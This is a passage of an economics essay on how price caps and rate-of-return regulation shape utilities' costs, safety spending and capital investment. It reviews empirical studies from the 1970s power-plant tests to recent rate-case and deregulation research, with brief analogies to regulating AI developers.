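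Even if the regulator keeps the promise, the company keeps its savings only until the next reset. With a reset every five years and interest at 8%, a company that finds a permanent saving just after a reset keeps about 32% of the saving's value. If it finds the same saving a year before the next reset, it keeps about 7%. Joskow reports that British companies seemed to make their greatest efforts to cut costs early in each period.

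Price caps haven't done away with the rate base either. At each reset, British regulators set an allowance for capital in the traditional way and applied their statistical comparisons mostly to operating costs. A company under such a cap may therefore still prefer equipment to staff. Regulators also let companies pass some costs on to customers. British Gas could pass on the cost of buying gas, which made up nearly half its total costs, according to another World Bank account.

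Beesley and Littlechild concluded in *The Regulation of Privatized Monopolies in the United Kingdom* (1989) that price regulation is likely to work better where technology changes slowly. To set X for an AI developer, a regulator would have to forecast five years of progress in chips and algorithms, and a mistake could bankrupt the company or make it enormously profitable.

### Cutting quality when the price is fixed

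A company with a fixed price can raise its profit by finding a cheaper way to do the same work or by doing worse work, and its accounts show a saving in both cases.

Suppose a network company could spend $20 a year per home to prevent a winter power cut that each household would pay $30 to avoid. The company would spend the money if it could charge households for the improvement. Under a price cap, it gains only if better service leads people to buy more electricity. If the extra sales bring in $5 per home after the cost of supplying the extra electricity, the company would lose $15 per home, so it would not make the improvement.

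Michael Spence worked out the general case in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975). With the price fixed, a firm improves quality only until

(price − cost of one more unit) × extra units sold = cost of the improvement

This condition leaves out what the improvement is worth to customers who would have bought the product anyway, so the firm provides too little quality. An unregulated monopoly can charge for quality, but it responds to the customers who are closest to leaving. They may value quality more or less than other customers do, so the monopoly may provide too much or too little.

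Spence also saw an advantage in rate-of-return regulation. A firm that wants a bigger rate base has a reason to improve quality where that requires capital. Some of what the Averch–Johnson model counts as waste may therefore be sturdier poles and spare transformers that customers value. The argument doesn't apply to quality that depends on labour, such as careful inspection.

A regulator could add a reward for good service, but only for the parts of it that somebody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks. In one of their examples, a factory worker has to produce goods and look after a machine. If the employer pays for each item produced, the worker produces more and neglects the machine. To get both done, the employer has to reward an hour spent on either task equally. If the employer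 can't measure care of the machine at all, the best contract may be a flat wage with no bonus for output.

Full cost recovery resembles the flat wage, and a price cap resembles payment by the item. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention that Laffont and Tirole independently found that worries about quality help explain why buyers agree to reimburse a supplier's costs. By this argument, a regulator who can't tell whether a company is maintaining its pipes should hesitate to reward it strongly for low costs, even if some padding results. The argument assumes that people will do a reasonable job without a bonus, which Leibenstein would have doubted.

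Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the work that is easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. A regulator could try something similar by capping most of a company's costs and reimbursing its safety spending separately. But the company decides how to label its spending. Joskow warns that companies can exploit the line between operating and capital costs when regulators treat the two differently, and a separate safety account would encourage the same behaviour. For example, if safety inspectors and meter readers shared a truck, the company would probably label its whole cost as safety spending.

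### Why safety is easy to cut

Households notice a power cut the same day, but they don't notice a missed inspection. Suppose an inspection programme costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. It prevents $20 million of expected damage a year, so it is well worth having.

The company may still want to cancel the programme. If it would bear only 40% of the damage, and victims, neighbours and taxpayers would bear the rest, the programme saves it $8 million a year, which is less than the programme costs. The harm may also come late. A cracked rail can carry trains for months before it breaks, as one did at Hatfield in England in 2000, and corrosion in a pipe can take far longer to cause a failure. If neglect takes ten years to cause a disaster and interest is 8%, the $8 million is worth only $3.7 million when the company decides. By the time of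 the disaster, the managers who cancelled the programme may have received bonuses for the savings and left.

Disasters are also too rare for a regulator to tell from them whether the company has carried out the programme. The company's chance of getting through a five-year price period with no disaster is about 90% without the programme and 95% with it.

Regulators can instead count things that happen more often, such as gas leaks or overdue inspections. These counts help if they track the risk of disaster, but a company that earns a bonus for completing inspections has a reason to rush them. However a regulator sets prices, companies also have other reasons to avoid disasters: they fear lawsuits and prosecution, and many engineers would be ashamed to run a dangerous plant. A price cap makes cutting safety spending more tempting, but some companies will resist.

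### One safety programme under four rules

The size of the temptation depends on how the regulator treats the spending. For example, a company might be considering $100 million of safety spending, with an allowed return, s, of 10% and a cost of capital, r, of 8%.

| Treatment of the $100 million | Effect on profit |
|---|---|
| Immediate pass-through to customers | None |
| Operating cost between rate cases, not recovered | −$100 million |
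| Capital, depreciated evenly over 20 years | +$21 million |
| Price cap | −$100 million + accident costs and penalties avoided |

The rate base starts at $100 million and falls by $5 million a year, so the 20 yearly balances add up to $1,050 million. The company earns 2 percentage points a year more on those balances than its investors require, which comes to the $21 million. Because that money arrives over 20 years, it is worth about $13 million at the start. Customers pay $205 million in all, of which $100 million repays the investment and $105 million is returns.

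The first three results assume that customers would have paid for any accidents, so the company gains nothing by preventing them. If shareholders would have paid, the accident costs they avoid should be counted in every row. These avoided costs matter most where the company has no other way to recover its spending. Suppose the spending would prevent $150 million of damage, of which the company would have borne $60 million. Under the price cap, the company loses $40 million by going ahead, although the programme is worth more than it costs. If the regulator charged the company for the other $90 million of damage when it occurred, the company would gain $50 million instead. This works only if the regulator can trace the damage to the company and the company has enough money to pay.

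With full pass-through, the company no longer has a reason to refuse the programme, but it also has no reason to spend the money well. If the regulator makes the company bear half the cost, the company will spend more carefully but lose $50 million on the programme, before counting any savings from avoided accidents.

The form of regulation also affects what kind of safety the company buys. Suppose $60 million of inspection crews would prevent as many fires as $100 million of buried lines. Under rate-of-return regulation, the company still prefers the lines, because it gains $21 million from them and at best breaks even on the crews. Under a price cap that covers both kinds of spending, the company would choose the crews, if it bought either.

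An AI developer would face a similar choice between hiring people to study a model's behaviour and buying chips to run automated tests on it. Under rate-of-return regulation, it would earn a profit only on the chips, even if the researchers were more likely to find something dangerous. A regulator could remove the incentive to favour chips by allowing a profit on salaries as well, but the developer would then earn more by padding its payroll.

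## Statistical tests of overinvestment by utilities

Since 1974, economists have used data from American electric utilities to test for the Averch–Johnson effect. Most early studies found too much capital, but their methods could have produced that result even for companies with no bias toward capital. The best recent evidence, from four decades of rate cases, suggests that a utility owns 2% to 4% more capital when its commission raises its allowed return on equity by one percentage point. Some of that capital may be worth having, because other research finds that utilities invest too little in their local grids.

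### How a test works

A firm that produces at the lowest cost gets the same extra output from the last dollar it spends on each input. If MP_K and MP_L are the extra output from one more unit of capital and one more unit of labour, this means that

MP_K / MP_L = r / w

In the Averch–Johnson model, a firm under a limit on its return chooses a different mix:

MP_K / MP_L = (r − λs) / ((1 − λ)w)

As before, λ measures how much the limit costs the firm. If λ is zero, the two conditions are identical and the firm has no bias. One way to test for bias is to estimate λ and check whether it is further from zero than chance would explain.

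Nobody can observe MP_K and MP_L directly, so economists collect data on the inputs and output of many plants and fit a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. With the formula in the earlier worked example, √(KL), MP_K / MP_L equals L/K. A firm with 25 units of capital per unit of labour has a ratio of 0.04, whereas the cheapest mix would give 0.10. If the firm's allowed return is 12%, λ is 0.75.

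Other tests use a cost function, which gives a firm's total cost for any level of output and any set of input prices. If regulation doesn't distort the firm's choices, its costs depend on the cost of capital, r, but not on the allowed rate of return, s. Economists fit the function once with s and once without it, then check whether including s improves the fit by more than chance would.

Most of the tests use power plants, which all make the same product. Plant designers can also choose how much capital to use, since a more expensive plant may burn less fuel per unit of electricity.

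### The power-plant studies of the 1970s

Courville and Robert Spann published the first two tests in the same issue of a journal. Courville's *Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry* (1974) compared a cross-section of power plants and reported strong confirmation of the overinvestment effect, and Spann's study reached the same conclusion. Over the next few years, Hayashi and Trapani found a bias in utilities' ratios of capital to labour, and Thomas Cowing found one by estimating how utilities' profits varied with prices and the return limit.

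In *An Empirical Test of Regulatory Effects* (1975), Petersen tested the model's odder prediction, that a tighter limit on returns makes the bias toward capital worse. He used three measures of how strict each regulator was. Lower allowed returns were associated with higher costs and with a larger share of costs going to capital, as the model predicts.

Other studies disagreed. William Boyes found no bias in 1976, and a working paper from the California Institute of Technology, *Has the Averch-Johnson Effect Been Empirically Verified?*, concluded that it had not. *Effectiveness of regulation in the electric utility industry* found the effect in fewer than half of ninety privately owned utilities from the 1960s, most often where regulation was strict.

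Zimmer (1977), in *Regulatory Effectiveness in the Electric Utility Industry*, tried to improve on the earlier tests with a cost function that let utilities substitute freely between capital, fuel and labour. He fitted it to 62 private utilities for each year from 1968 to 1972. In the table, a test statistic above 13.28 means that a utility's costs varied with its allowed return by more than chance would explain, at the 1% level. The last column gives the t-ratio for the term that links capital to the allowed return. The model predicts a negative t-ratio, and a value above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to arise by chance.

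| Year | Test statistic | t-ratio, capital and allowed return |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 39.74 | −1.33 |
| 1969 | 17.76 | 0.25 |
| 1970 | 31.64 | −0.20 |
| 1971 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 1972 | 23.98 | −4.22 |

Zimmer concluded that regulation was effective in every year but 1971, when he thought the industry's profits were still recovering from a recession and had not reached the limit. He then inferred overinvestment from the theory, which predicts that a firm affected by the limit will use too much capital. His estimates support that inference only for 1972. For the other years, they show that costs varied with the allowed return, but not that utilities bought more capital because of it.

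### Why the early results are weak

Almost all these studies used the return a utility actually earned, z, in place of the return its regulator allowed, s. According to *A Note on Allowed and Realized Rates of Return* (Rothwell and Eastman, 1986), this substitution makes a test too likely to find overinvestment.

Suppose demand falls short of a utility's forecast, leaving it with more plant than it needs. It earns less revenue per dollar of capital, so its actual return drops even if the commission hasn't changed the allowed return. An economist who takes the low return as a sign of strict regulation will conclude that strict regulation caused the surplus plant. Rothwell and Eastman list Petersen and Spann among those who used actual returns, and this mistake would produce the kind of result Petersen found.

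Rothwell and Eastman compared utilities' earned and allowed returns from 1973 to 1982, using averages for each state. Utilities earned less than their allowed return in every year after 1973, and by 1981 the shortfall was 1.4 percentage points. Comparing the allowed return, s, with the cost of capital, r, produced worse results for the model, which requires s to be above r. When they estimated r from financial markets, s exceeded it by about 2 points in 1977 but was 1.8 points below it in 1981. A utility whose allowed return is below its cost of capital should avoid new investment if it can.

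Even the premium of the mid-1970s is doubtful. Rothwell and Eastman's market estimate of r includes only half of the interest on debt, because companies could deduct interest from their taxable income. But an allowed return covers all the interest. If interest were 8% and debt were half of a utility's capital, including all the interest would add 2 percentage points to r, enough to eliminate the premium in 1977. Their other measure of r shows a premium in every year, but they calculated it partly from the returns utilities were earning on equity, so it can't show what investors required.

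Errors in r also affect the tests directly, because the price of capital depends on it. A utility pays for a turbine once and uses it for decades, so the economist has to work out a yearly price. Leaving taxes aside, this is

yearly price of capital = purchase price × (r + rate of depreciation)

Zimmer criticised the earlier studies for measuring this price badly. In the worked example, which has no depreciation, a firm whose investors require an 8% return minimises its costs with 12.5 units of capital per unit of labour. An economist who believes they require 10% will calculate that the cheapest ratio is 10 and wrongly report that the firm has 25% too much capital for its workforce.

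The age of the plants causes a similar problem. Most of the tests used single-period models, in which a firm chooses all its capital at today's prices, but real utilities were running plants designed many years earlier. If a utility built a plant when investors required 5%, the cheapest ratio in the example was 20. Once investors require 10%, the cheapest ratio is 10, and the plant looks twice as capital-intensive as it should be. The utility can't exchange an old power station for more workers whenever interest rates rise, so the high ratio doesn't show that it overinvested. Interest rates rose through the late 1960s and the 1970s, so this error would also have biased the tests towards finding the Averch–Johnson effect.

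Most tests also assume that a utility maximises profit. Czamanski, Henderson and colleagues (1980), in *Regulation as a System of Incentives*, doubted this, because a utility faces few of the pressures that make other managers pursue profit. They reviewed several of the power-plant studies for evidence that managers like to spend on staff. If managers overspend on everything, a test that compares only the proportions of the inputs will miss most of the waste.

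By 2005 Joskow regarded the evidence that rate-of-return regulation causes overinvestment as weak. Many studies had small samples, or compared different companies at a single point in time, which meant that other differences between the companies could explain the results. Others examined individual plants, although a regulator limits the return of the whole company.

### Four decades of rate cases

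Dunkle Werner and Jarvis avoided several of these problems by following the same companies over time. They used more than 3,500 American rate cases from 1980 to 2022, which record the returns commissions allowed. They matched many of the electricity cases to company accounts, which are available from 1994.

They first estimated how far allowed returns on equity exceeded the cost of equity. No single estimate is reliable, so they made several. The table gives the approximate range of each over the past three decades.

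| Benchmark | Allowed return minus benchmark, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Capital asset pricing model, central assumptions | 2 to 5 |
| Same model, assumptions that give a high cost of equity | 0.5 to 2 |
| Same model, assumptions that give a low cost of equity | 3 to 5 |
| Returns allowed to British utilities | 0 to 4 |
| Past returns, adjusted by half of each change in Treasury yields | 0 to 1 |

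The first three rows use the same formula and differ only in their assumptions about β and the market risk premium. The last two rows suggest that other regulators, or a simple rule, would have allowed a lower return, but they don't estimate the return American investors require.

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis think it most likely that utilities are overpaid today. One alternative is that regulators underpaid them in the past. Under the high-cost assumptions, allowed returns in the 1980s and 1990s would have been well below the cost of equity. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis find this implausible because utilities kept investing heavily, but it may well be true of the early 1980s. Rothwell and Eastman's market estimate shows a shortfall in 1980 and 1981, and utilities with half-built plants and a duty to serve their customers couldn't simply stop building. The premium of recent decades appears under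 all three sets of assumptions, so it doesn't depend on whether utilities were underpaid earlier.

#### Why the premium has lasted

Part of the reason is that allowed returns don't fully adjust to interest rates. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that when the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds changes by one percentage point, allowed returns on equity eventually change by about half a point. If yields fall by 4 points, the allowed return falls by only about 2, so the gap between them widens by about 2. The cost of equity may also fall by less than 4 points, if investors want more compensation for risk when yields are low.

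Commissions also raise allowed returns fairly quickly after Treasury yields rise, but take longer to lower them after yields fall. Both adjustments reach the same level within about six years, so the difference in speed helps utilities for a few years each time yields fall, but can't by itself explain a permanent premium.

The timing of rate cases may contribute to the premium, because a utility can usually choose when to file. Measured against Treasury yields, the premium is 0.14 points larger for each extra year between cases. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis take this as evidence that companies postpone a new case when the existing return is good for them. But yields fell for most of the period while each allowed return stayed fixed until the next case, so some of this link could appear even if companies did not time their filings.

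Commissions' habits also affect the returns they allow. In a 2019 study, Rode and Fischbeck found that changes in utilities' debt, in their β or in the market risk premium couldn't explain the growing gap. They suggested that commissioners were reluctant to let the return on equity fall below 10%. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that commissions often chose whole numbers, which is hard to defend as financial analysis. Allowed returns were about 0.3 percentage points lower in cases that ended in a ruling than in cases that settled.

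There is also weak support for Joskow's view that commissions pay more attention to prices than to returns. When wholesale energy is cheap, a commission can allow a higher return without raising bills. In Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's estimates, a doubling of wholesale prices goes with a premium about 0.2 points smaller. (The paper's text says that a 1% increase in prices reduces the premium by 0.3 points, which overstates its own regression result about a hundredfold.)

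#### The effect on capital

To measure the effect on investment, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis compared changes within each company from one rate case to the next:

change in log(capital) = α × change in premium + time effect + error

Suppose one utility's allowed return rises from 10% to 11% while other utilities' returns stay the same. If its capital then grows 3% more than theirs, α is about 0.03. Comparing growth in capital removes permanent differences between companies, such as their territory, and the time effect removes anything that affects all utilities at once, such as a recession.

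In their March 2025 draft, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that one more percentage point of return went with 3.4% more capital, with a margin of error from roughly 1% to 6%, based on about 1,300 rate cases. A separate estimate, using the rate base approved in the next case, gave 2.6%. They put the effect at 2% to 4% in the 2026 version of the paper, as they had in an earlier draft. For a utility with $10 billion of capital, that is an extra $200 million to $400 million. An AI developer's capital might respond faster, because it replaces its chips every few years, while a utility's plant lasts for decades and can't change much between two rate cases.

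The increase was clearest in local distribution grids. Zimmer had left grids out of his test because Courville's work suggested they offered little choice between capital and other inputs. For power plants, which the early studies relied on, the estimates were positive but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis describe their result as possible new evidence for the Averch–Johnson effect, but it doesn't match the model. In the model, a firm buys more capital when the regulator lowers the allowed return s towards the cost of capital r, which is what Petersen reported. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found more capital when the premium was higher. Their result fits a simpler idea, that a utility invests more when each dollar of investment earns more, and it suggests that a regulator could reduce capital spending by cutting the premium.

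The model also predicts a shift from other inputs towards capital. Company-wide operating costs didn't rise with the premium, which is consistent with such a shift. But in distribution, operating costs rose by 4.7% for each extra point of return, while capital rose by 3.1%. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis suggest that new equipment brings extra operating and maintenance costs. The companies may have expanded their grids without substituting equipment for labour.

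#### What the comparison can't rule out

A company's circumstances can change between rate cases in ways that affect both its return and its investment. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis acknowledge that a commission might become friendlier to a utility, allowing it a higher return and approving more of its projects. In that case the higher return wouldn't have caused the extra investment.

Higher investment could also lead to higher returns, rather than the other way round. A commission that wants a stronger grid or more local jobs may press a utility to build, then raise its return to help it finance the work. A large construction programme can also make a company riskier, so its investors require a higher return. If the benchmark doesn't account for this extra risk, the part of the return that compensates investors for it will look like a premium.

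To separate these explanations, an economist needs a factor that changes a utility's allowed return but has no other connection with its investment. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis considered several candidates and rejected them all. Their estimate is better than those of the 1970s, but without such a factor it is still a correlation that regulators' own decisions could have produced.

#### Who pays, and for what

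Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that excess returns cost customers an average of $7.2 billion a year over three decades, in 2019 dollars. The estimate ranges from $3.1 billion to $10.6 billion depending on the benchmark. Electricity customers bear more than four fifths of the cost, and their share equals roughly 3% of investor-owned utilities' revenue from electricity sales in 2019.

Of the $7.2 billion, $6.2 billion is the excess return on the capital that utilities already have, which is a transfer from customers to shareholders. Allowing for the extra capital adds only $1 billion, so Dunkle Werner and Jarvis call the distortion of investment a "largely second order effect".

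This conclusion depends on how much the extra capital is worth. The additional $1 billion is close to the excess return on that capital, but customers also pay the ordinary return and the depreciation. If the allowed return on equity rose from 10% to 11% for the utility in the first section, which has a $10 billion rate base that is half equity, its customers would pay another $50 million a year on the existing capital. If the company also added 3% to its capital, or $300 million, the excess return on the addition would be only $1.5 million a year, but the full return and depreciation would be $37.5 million in the first year. Customers lose only the $1.5 million if the new equipment is worth what it costs, but if it is worth nothing to them, the waste is nearly as large as the $50 million transfer. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis don't say how much capital would be best, and some of the increase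 may be existing equipment that only changed owners.

### Evidence that utilities build too little

A commission can also discourage useful investment. Before a utility builds a plant, the commission has a reason to promise it a fair return. After the plant is built, the commission can please customers by refusing to let the utility charge for it, since the utility can't move the plant elsewhere. A utility that expects this will hesitate to build.

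American utilities had reason for such fears in the 1980s, when commissions disallowed billions of dollars of spending, much of it on nuclear plants that had cost far more than planned. Thomas Lyon and John Mayo found in a 2005 paper that companies invested less after a disallowance, but other utilities in the same state mostly didn't unless they also had nuclear plants. If utilities had concluded that their commission would no longer keep its promises, all of them should have cut back. Most seem to have seen the disallowances as a penalty for bad management at particular companies.

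In practice, the companies that lost money through disallowances built less, although *Disallowances and overcapitalization in the U.S. electric utility industry* theorizes that the risk of a disallowance can make a utility use more capital.

In a 2018 paper, Claire Lim and Ali Yurukoglu estimated a model of electricity distribution in which regulators can't commit to future returns and can't fully observe how hard managers work. They concluded that utilities invest too little in equipment that would reduce power cuts, and would invest more if regulators could commit to future returns. More conservative states allowed higher returns, which encouraged investment, but their utilities also lost more electricity on the way to customers. Lim and Yurukoglu attributed those losses to weaker pressure on managers.

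Their study covers local grids, where Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found the clearest response to higher returns. If local grids are short of capital, some of the extra investment from the premium may be useful. But the premium is an expensive way to pay for it, because the higher return applies to all of a utility's equity, including what it invested decades ago. In the earlier example, customers pay shareholders an extra $50 million a year before the company builds anything new. If the commission could identify the worthwhile grid projects, it could approve those without raising the return.

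### The dispute over allowed returns

These findings are now part of a political argument over electricity bills. *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital* (Ellis, 2025), a report for the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, called on commissions to stop allowing utilities a higher return than investors require. Ellis estimated this premium from utilities' share prices. If a utility has $100 of equity in its rate base and earns 10% on it, investors who require 10% will pay about $100 for that equity. If they pay $150 and expect profits to stay the same, they are accepting a return of 6.7%. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis say Ellis's method gives a premium similar to their central estimate. Investors may also pay a high price because they expect the company to grow, so the simple calculation can exaggerate the premium. But growth in a rate base makes shares worth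 more than their book value only if the new capital also earns more than investors require.

The evidence gives some support to the industry's reply that cutting returns would drive investors away and, as Aaronson argued in 2026, weaken the grid. If Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's estimate is causal, a cut of one percentage point would leave utilities with 2% to 4% less capital. That reduction is modest, and British utilities have attracted investors with lower returns, though under different rules and in a different market.

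A large cut would be riskier, because the estimate comes from a period when returns were probably above the cost of equity. If returns fall below that cost, a utility has a reason to postpone whatever it can. A cut of 2 points would have left shareholders a premium for most of the past three decades under the central assumptions, but would have eliminated it under the high-cost assumptions.

Czamanski and colleagues had made another argument against setting allowed returns too low. If a commission can't detect all of a utility's waste, it may have to let the company earn more than its investors require. Without that extra profit to protect, managers have little reason to avoid padding costs.

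Dunkle Werner and Jarvis recommend that commissions review returns on a fixed schedule, so that utilities can't choose the timing, and publish their own estimate of the cost of equity before the utility makes its request. They also recommend hiring more financial experts. Some commissions already adjust returns automatically when bond yields change, but this has done little to stop the premium from growing. In a 2017 report, California's regulators suggested that their formula might have helped keep returns from falling after the 2008 financial crisis, while the national average fell.

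## Comparisons of power plants before and after deregulation

In the late 1990s, nearly half the American states began to stop basing power plants' prices on their costs, while the rest kept doing so, so economists can compare similar plants under the two systems over time. They found that owners who could no longer count on recovering their costs employed slightly fewer people, in some cases paid much less for coal, and kept nuclear reactors running for more of the year. The reactors don't seem to have become less safe, though economists disagree about whether they became safer. Customers may not have gained from the savings, since one large study found that prices rose in deregulated markets even as costs fell.

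### How the comparison works

Before deregulation, one company in each area typically owned both the power plants and the wires. Under the new laws, many of these companies divested their plants, meaning they sold them or transferred them to affiliates outside the state commission's control. The wires stayed under regulation. The plants' owners now bid to supply electricity. The grid operator accepts the cheapest bids first and, in most markets, pays every plant it uses the price of the highest bid it accepts. Owners keep what they save by cutting costs, and they may not get to run a plant whose costs are too high.

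Every state had at least held hearings on deregulation by 1998. California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001 then discouraged the remaining states, and no more passed deregulation laws. Some states kept regulation partly because they had moved slowly, which makes them a useful comparison group. The comparison isn't random, though, since the states that deregulated tended to have higher electricity prices already.

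The method compares changes, not levels:

effect = change at deregulated plants − change at regulated plants

Suppose the price of coal rises from $1.40 to $1.50 per unit of heat at a plant that its utility has sold, and from $1.30 to $1.60 at a regulated plant nearby. The price has risen by 20 cents less at the sold plant, and the method treats this difference as the effect of deregulation. This is right only if the two prices would have risen by the same amount without deregulation.

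The method also measures the combined effect of several changes, so it can show that costs fell but not which change was responsible. The owners of sold plants lost the allowed return on capital, the pass-through of fuel costs and their protection from rivals, and many plants got new managers.

### Staff and maintenance

Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram (2007), in *Do Markets Reduce Costs?*, studied large plants that burned coal, oil or gas between 1981 and 1999. They dated deregulation from a state's first formal hearings, because utilities often began cutting costs before the laws passed. They compared private plants in states that deregulated with private plants in states that kept regulation, and with plants owned by governments or cooperatives, which the reforms mostly did not affect.

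| Change at private plants in deregulating states | Compared with other private plants | Compared with public and cooperative plants |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | −3% | −6% |
| Operating costs other than fuel, including wages | −5% | −12% |
| Fuel burned per unit of electricity | No measurable change | No measurable change |

The second column may understate the effect, because utilities in the other states could have cut costs too, fearing that their own legislatures would deregulate next. The last column may overstate it if the public plants became more expensive for reasons unrelated to deregulation.

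Plants dropped out of the data when utilities sold them, so most of these savings came from companies that were still utilities. Many states froze these utilities' prices while legislators debated the reform, so the companies could keep what they saved. The savings are therefore evidence for the effect of regulatory lag as well as competition.

After deregulation, staffing and spending both fell by 10% to 12% at plants that had used more of them than their characteristics would predict, with no measurable change at the leaner plants. This suggests that the wasteful plants weren't just recovering from a few bad years, because in that case staffing and spending should also have risen at the lean plants as their good luck ended.

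Company accounts show a similar pattern. From 1990 to 1996, the cost of generating a unit of electricity fell by 13.5% at utilities in the deregulating states and by 5.1% at the others, though chance could just about explain the gap. The costs of running the wires, which faced no competition, changed by similar amounts in both groups.

Some of the spending that owners cut may have been useful. Operating costs include repairs and engineering, and the data include a plant's annual output but not whether it was available when demand was highest. An owner who put off maintenance would look efficient in this study until something broke. Breakdowns also affect the estimate because they raise repair costs and reduce output at the same time. When Fabrizio and colleagues allowed for this, their estimate of the saving in operating costs fell from 9% to 5%.

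### Managers' taste for staff and pay

A 3% cut in staff is small compared with the savings Leibenstein reported from reorganised factories. The cut gives some support to the theory of expense preference, but it would be the same size if managers had just never bothered to review staffing.

Franklin Edwards tested directly for expense preference in a 1977 study of American banks, another regulated industry, and found that banks with more market power spent more on staff. Those banks might also have offered more service, which requires more staff. That same year, Walter Primeaux compared city-owned electric utilities that had a local competitor with similar ones that had none, and found that those with a competitor had lower costs. His result supports the idea that pressure reduces waste, but it doesn't show who benefited from the waste.

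Pay is even harder to interpret. Wallace Hendricks suggested in 1975 that utilities bargain less hard over wages when they can easily pass the cost on to customers. In trucking, wages fell substantially after deregulation, which Fabrizio and colleagues read as a sign that workers had been sharing in the profits of regulation. Electricity workers are also highly unionised, so high wages might reflect strong unions rather than generous managers. Fabrizio and colleagues had only average wages for each state's utilities, so they couldn't test whether individual plants had been paying too much.

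### The price of coal

Fuel is the largest operating cost of a coal plant. In *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, Cicala (2014) used confidential data on coal deliveries from 1990 to 2009 to study what happened when owners could no longer pass this cost through to customers. He compared 87 divested plants with regulated or publicly owned plants within 200 miles that had burned the same type of coal in 1997. The distance matters because transport can cost as much as the coal. Deregulation reduced the price owners paid for coal by about 12%, saving roughly $1 billion a year.

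One company accounts for much of this figure. In a comment with the same title, Han, Houde and colleagues (2021) repeated the analysis with methods that give less weight to extreme cases.

| Method | Estimated change in coal price |
|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison, all plants | −12% |
| Methods that give less weight to extreme cases | −3% to −5% |
| Ordinary comparison, leaving out or adjusting for Commonwealth Edison | −5% to −6% |

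Only the first result is statistically significant, and it loses significance if the calculation allows for plants with the same owner tending to have similar prices.

Commonwealth Edison, an Illinois utility, owned seven of the divested plants. In the 1970s it signed long-term contracts with mines in Montana and Wyoming, and the market price of coal then fell. In 1990 it was paying $55.62 a ton for coal that Detroit Edison bought from the same mine for $30.16. The city of Chicago and state officials objected, and the state commission investigated. The company renegotiated its contracts in late 1992, and a settlement the next year made it repay customers for coal costs that the state considered imprudent. Illinois held its first hearing on deregulation in 1995. About two thirds of the fall in the company's coal price had occurred before it sold the plants.

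An ordinary comparison of average prices before and after the sale makes deregulation look responsible for a decline that began years earlier. Han and colleagues accept that the sale may have caused some of the later decline. Commonwealth Edison paid the buyer $350 million to take over its expensive commitments to one of the mines, and the buyer then paid to end the contract. But Han and colleagues think the price would probably have kept falling under regulation.

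Cicala (2021), in a reply with the same title, objected to excluding the plants with the most to gain. He found that owners who had been paying more for fuel than their neighbours cut the price they paid by a dollar for every dollar of the excess. His objection is fair as it applies to the total saving, since waste is bound to be concentrated in wasteful companies. But it doesn't settle whether the sale or the earlier pressure from the state ended Commonwealth Edison's waste, and no regulated company had a similar enough history for comparison.

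The typical plant probably saved little. *Agency Frictions and Procurement* (Abito, Han and colleagues, 2021) found savings at companies that were stuck with bad contracts, had a strong bargaining position with the mines, or had not already been under a scheme that rewarded low costs. The Illinois case also shows that a commission can reduce padding without deregulation if it is willing to threaten to disallow costs.

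Commissions can check the price of some purchases more easily than others. Cicala's original study also covered 109 divested gas plants, and on average the price they paid for gas didn't change after divestiture. Many utilities had owned both coal and gas plants, so the difference between the two fuels was unlikely to come from their managers. Gas is much the same everywhere, and a commission can look up its public price. Coal varies in quality, plants have to be adjusted to burn it, and the contracts are confidential, so a utility can more easily explain away a high price. For the same reason, a regulator could check what an AI developer pays for electricity more easily than what it pays for custom chips under a private contract.

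### Favours to local mines

A utility may overpay for coal because its state wants it to buy locally. To protect mining jobs, some state legislatures tried to make utilities buy local coal, with measures that ranged from subsidies to quotas. Courts struck down such laws for interfering with trade between states, but officials had other ways to put pressure on utilities that bought coal elsewhere.

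Among plants that had burned coal from their own state in 1997, the share of coal bought in-state fell by about 25% after divestiture, compared with similar plants that utilities or public bodies kept. Across all the divested plants, the coal now came from seams about 30% thicker and nearly 50% closer to the surface, and took about 25% less labour to mine. The country therefore used fewer resources to produce the same electricity, whereas a lower price from the same mines would only have moved money from the mines to the power companies.

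Rewarding managers for low costs might do little about this kind of overpayment, because even a careful manager would still have to please the state. Cicala couldn't determine how much of the excess in coal states came from politics rather than careless buying. Commonwealth Edison's contracts were with mines more than a thousand kilometres from Illinois, so protecting local miners can't explain them.

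### Scrubbers or cleaner coal

Owners of coal plants also had to choose between equipment and fuel when Congress limited sulphur emissions in 1990. They could install a scrubber, which removes sulphur from the exhaust, or switch to lower-sulphur coal. They could also buy permits from other owners. A scrubber cost about $400 per kilowatt of capacity, or $200 million for a 500-megawatt unit. A utility could hope to earn a return on the scrubber but not on the coal.

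Cicala compared generating units that had no scrubber in 1997. Of roughly 200 units at divested plants, only three got one within six years of the sale. By 2009 the divested units were about half as likely as the regulated ones to have added a scrubber and more likely to have switched to low-sulphur coal. Meredith Fowlie found a similar pattern in a 2010 study of how plants met limits on nitrogen oxides.

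This is better evidence for the Averch–Johnson effect than the tests of the 1970s, because it concerns a specific choice between two ways of doing the same job. But it has two weaknesses. Owners of high-sulphur coal mines also wanted utilities to install scrubbers, so local politics could have pushed companies in the same direction as the allowed return. And a plant owner who has to sell electricity at an uncertain market price has good reason to avoid a $200 million investment, even if a regulated company would be right to make it. Part of the gap may come from the new owners' caution rather than the utilities' bias.

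A scrubber, the capital-heavy choice, also cuts a plant's sulphur emissions more than low-sulphur coal does. That fits Spence's point about capital and quality, but the public gained less from the scrubbers than it might have, because the law capped total emissions across all plants and let a plant that emitted less sell its spare permits to another.

A preference for scrubbers explains little of the difference in fuel prices, since about 90% of the estimated saving on coal came from plants that hadn't switched to low-sulphur coal.

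### Nuclear output

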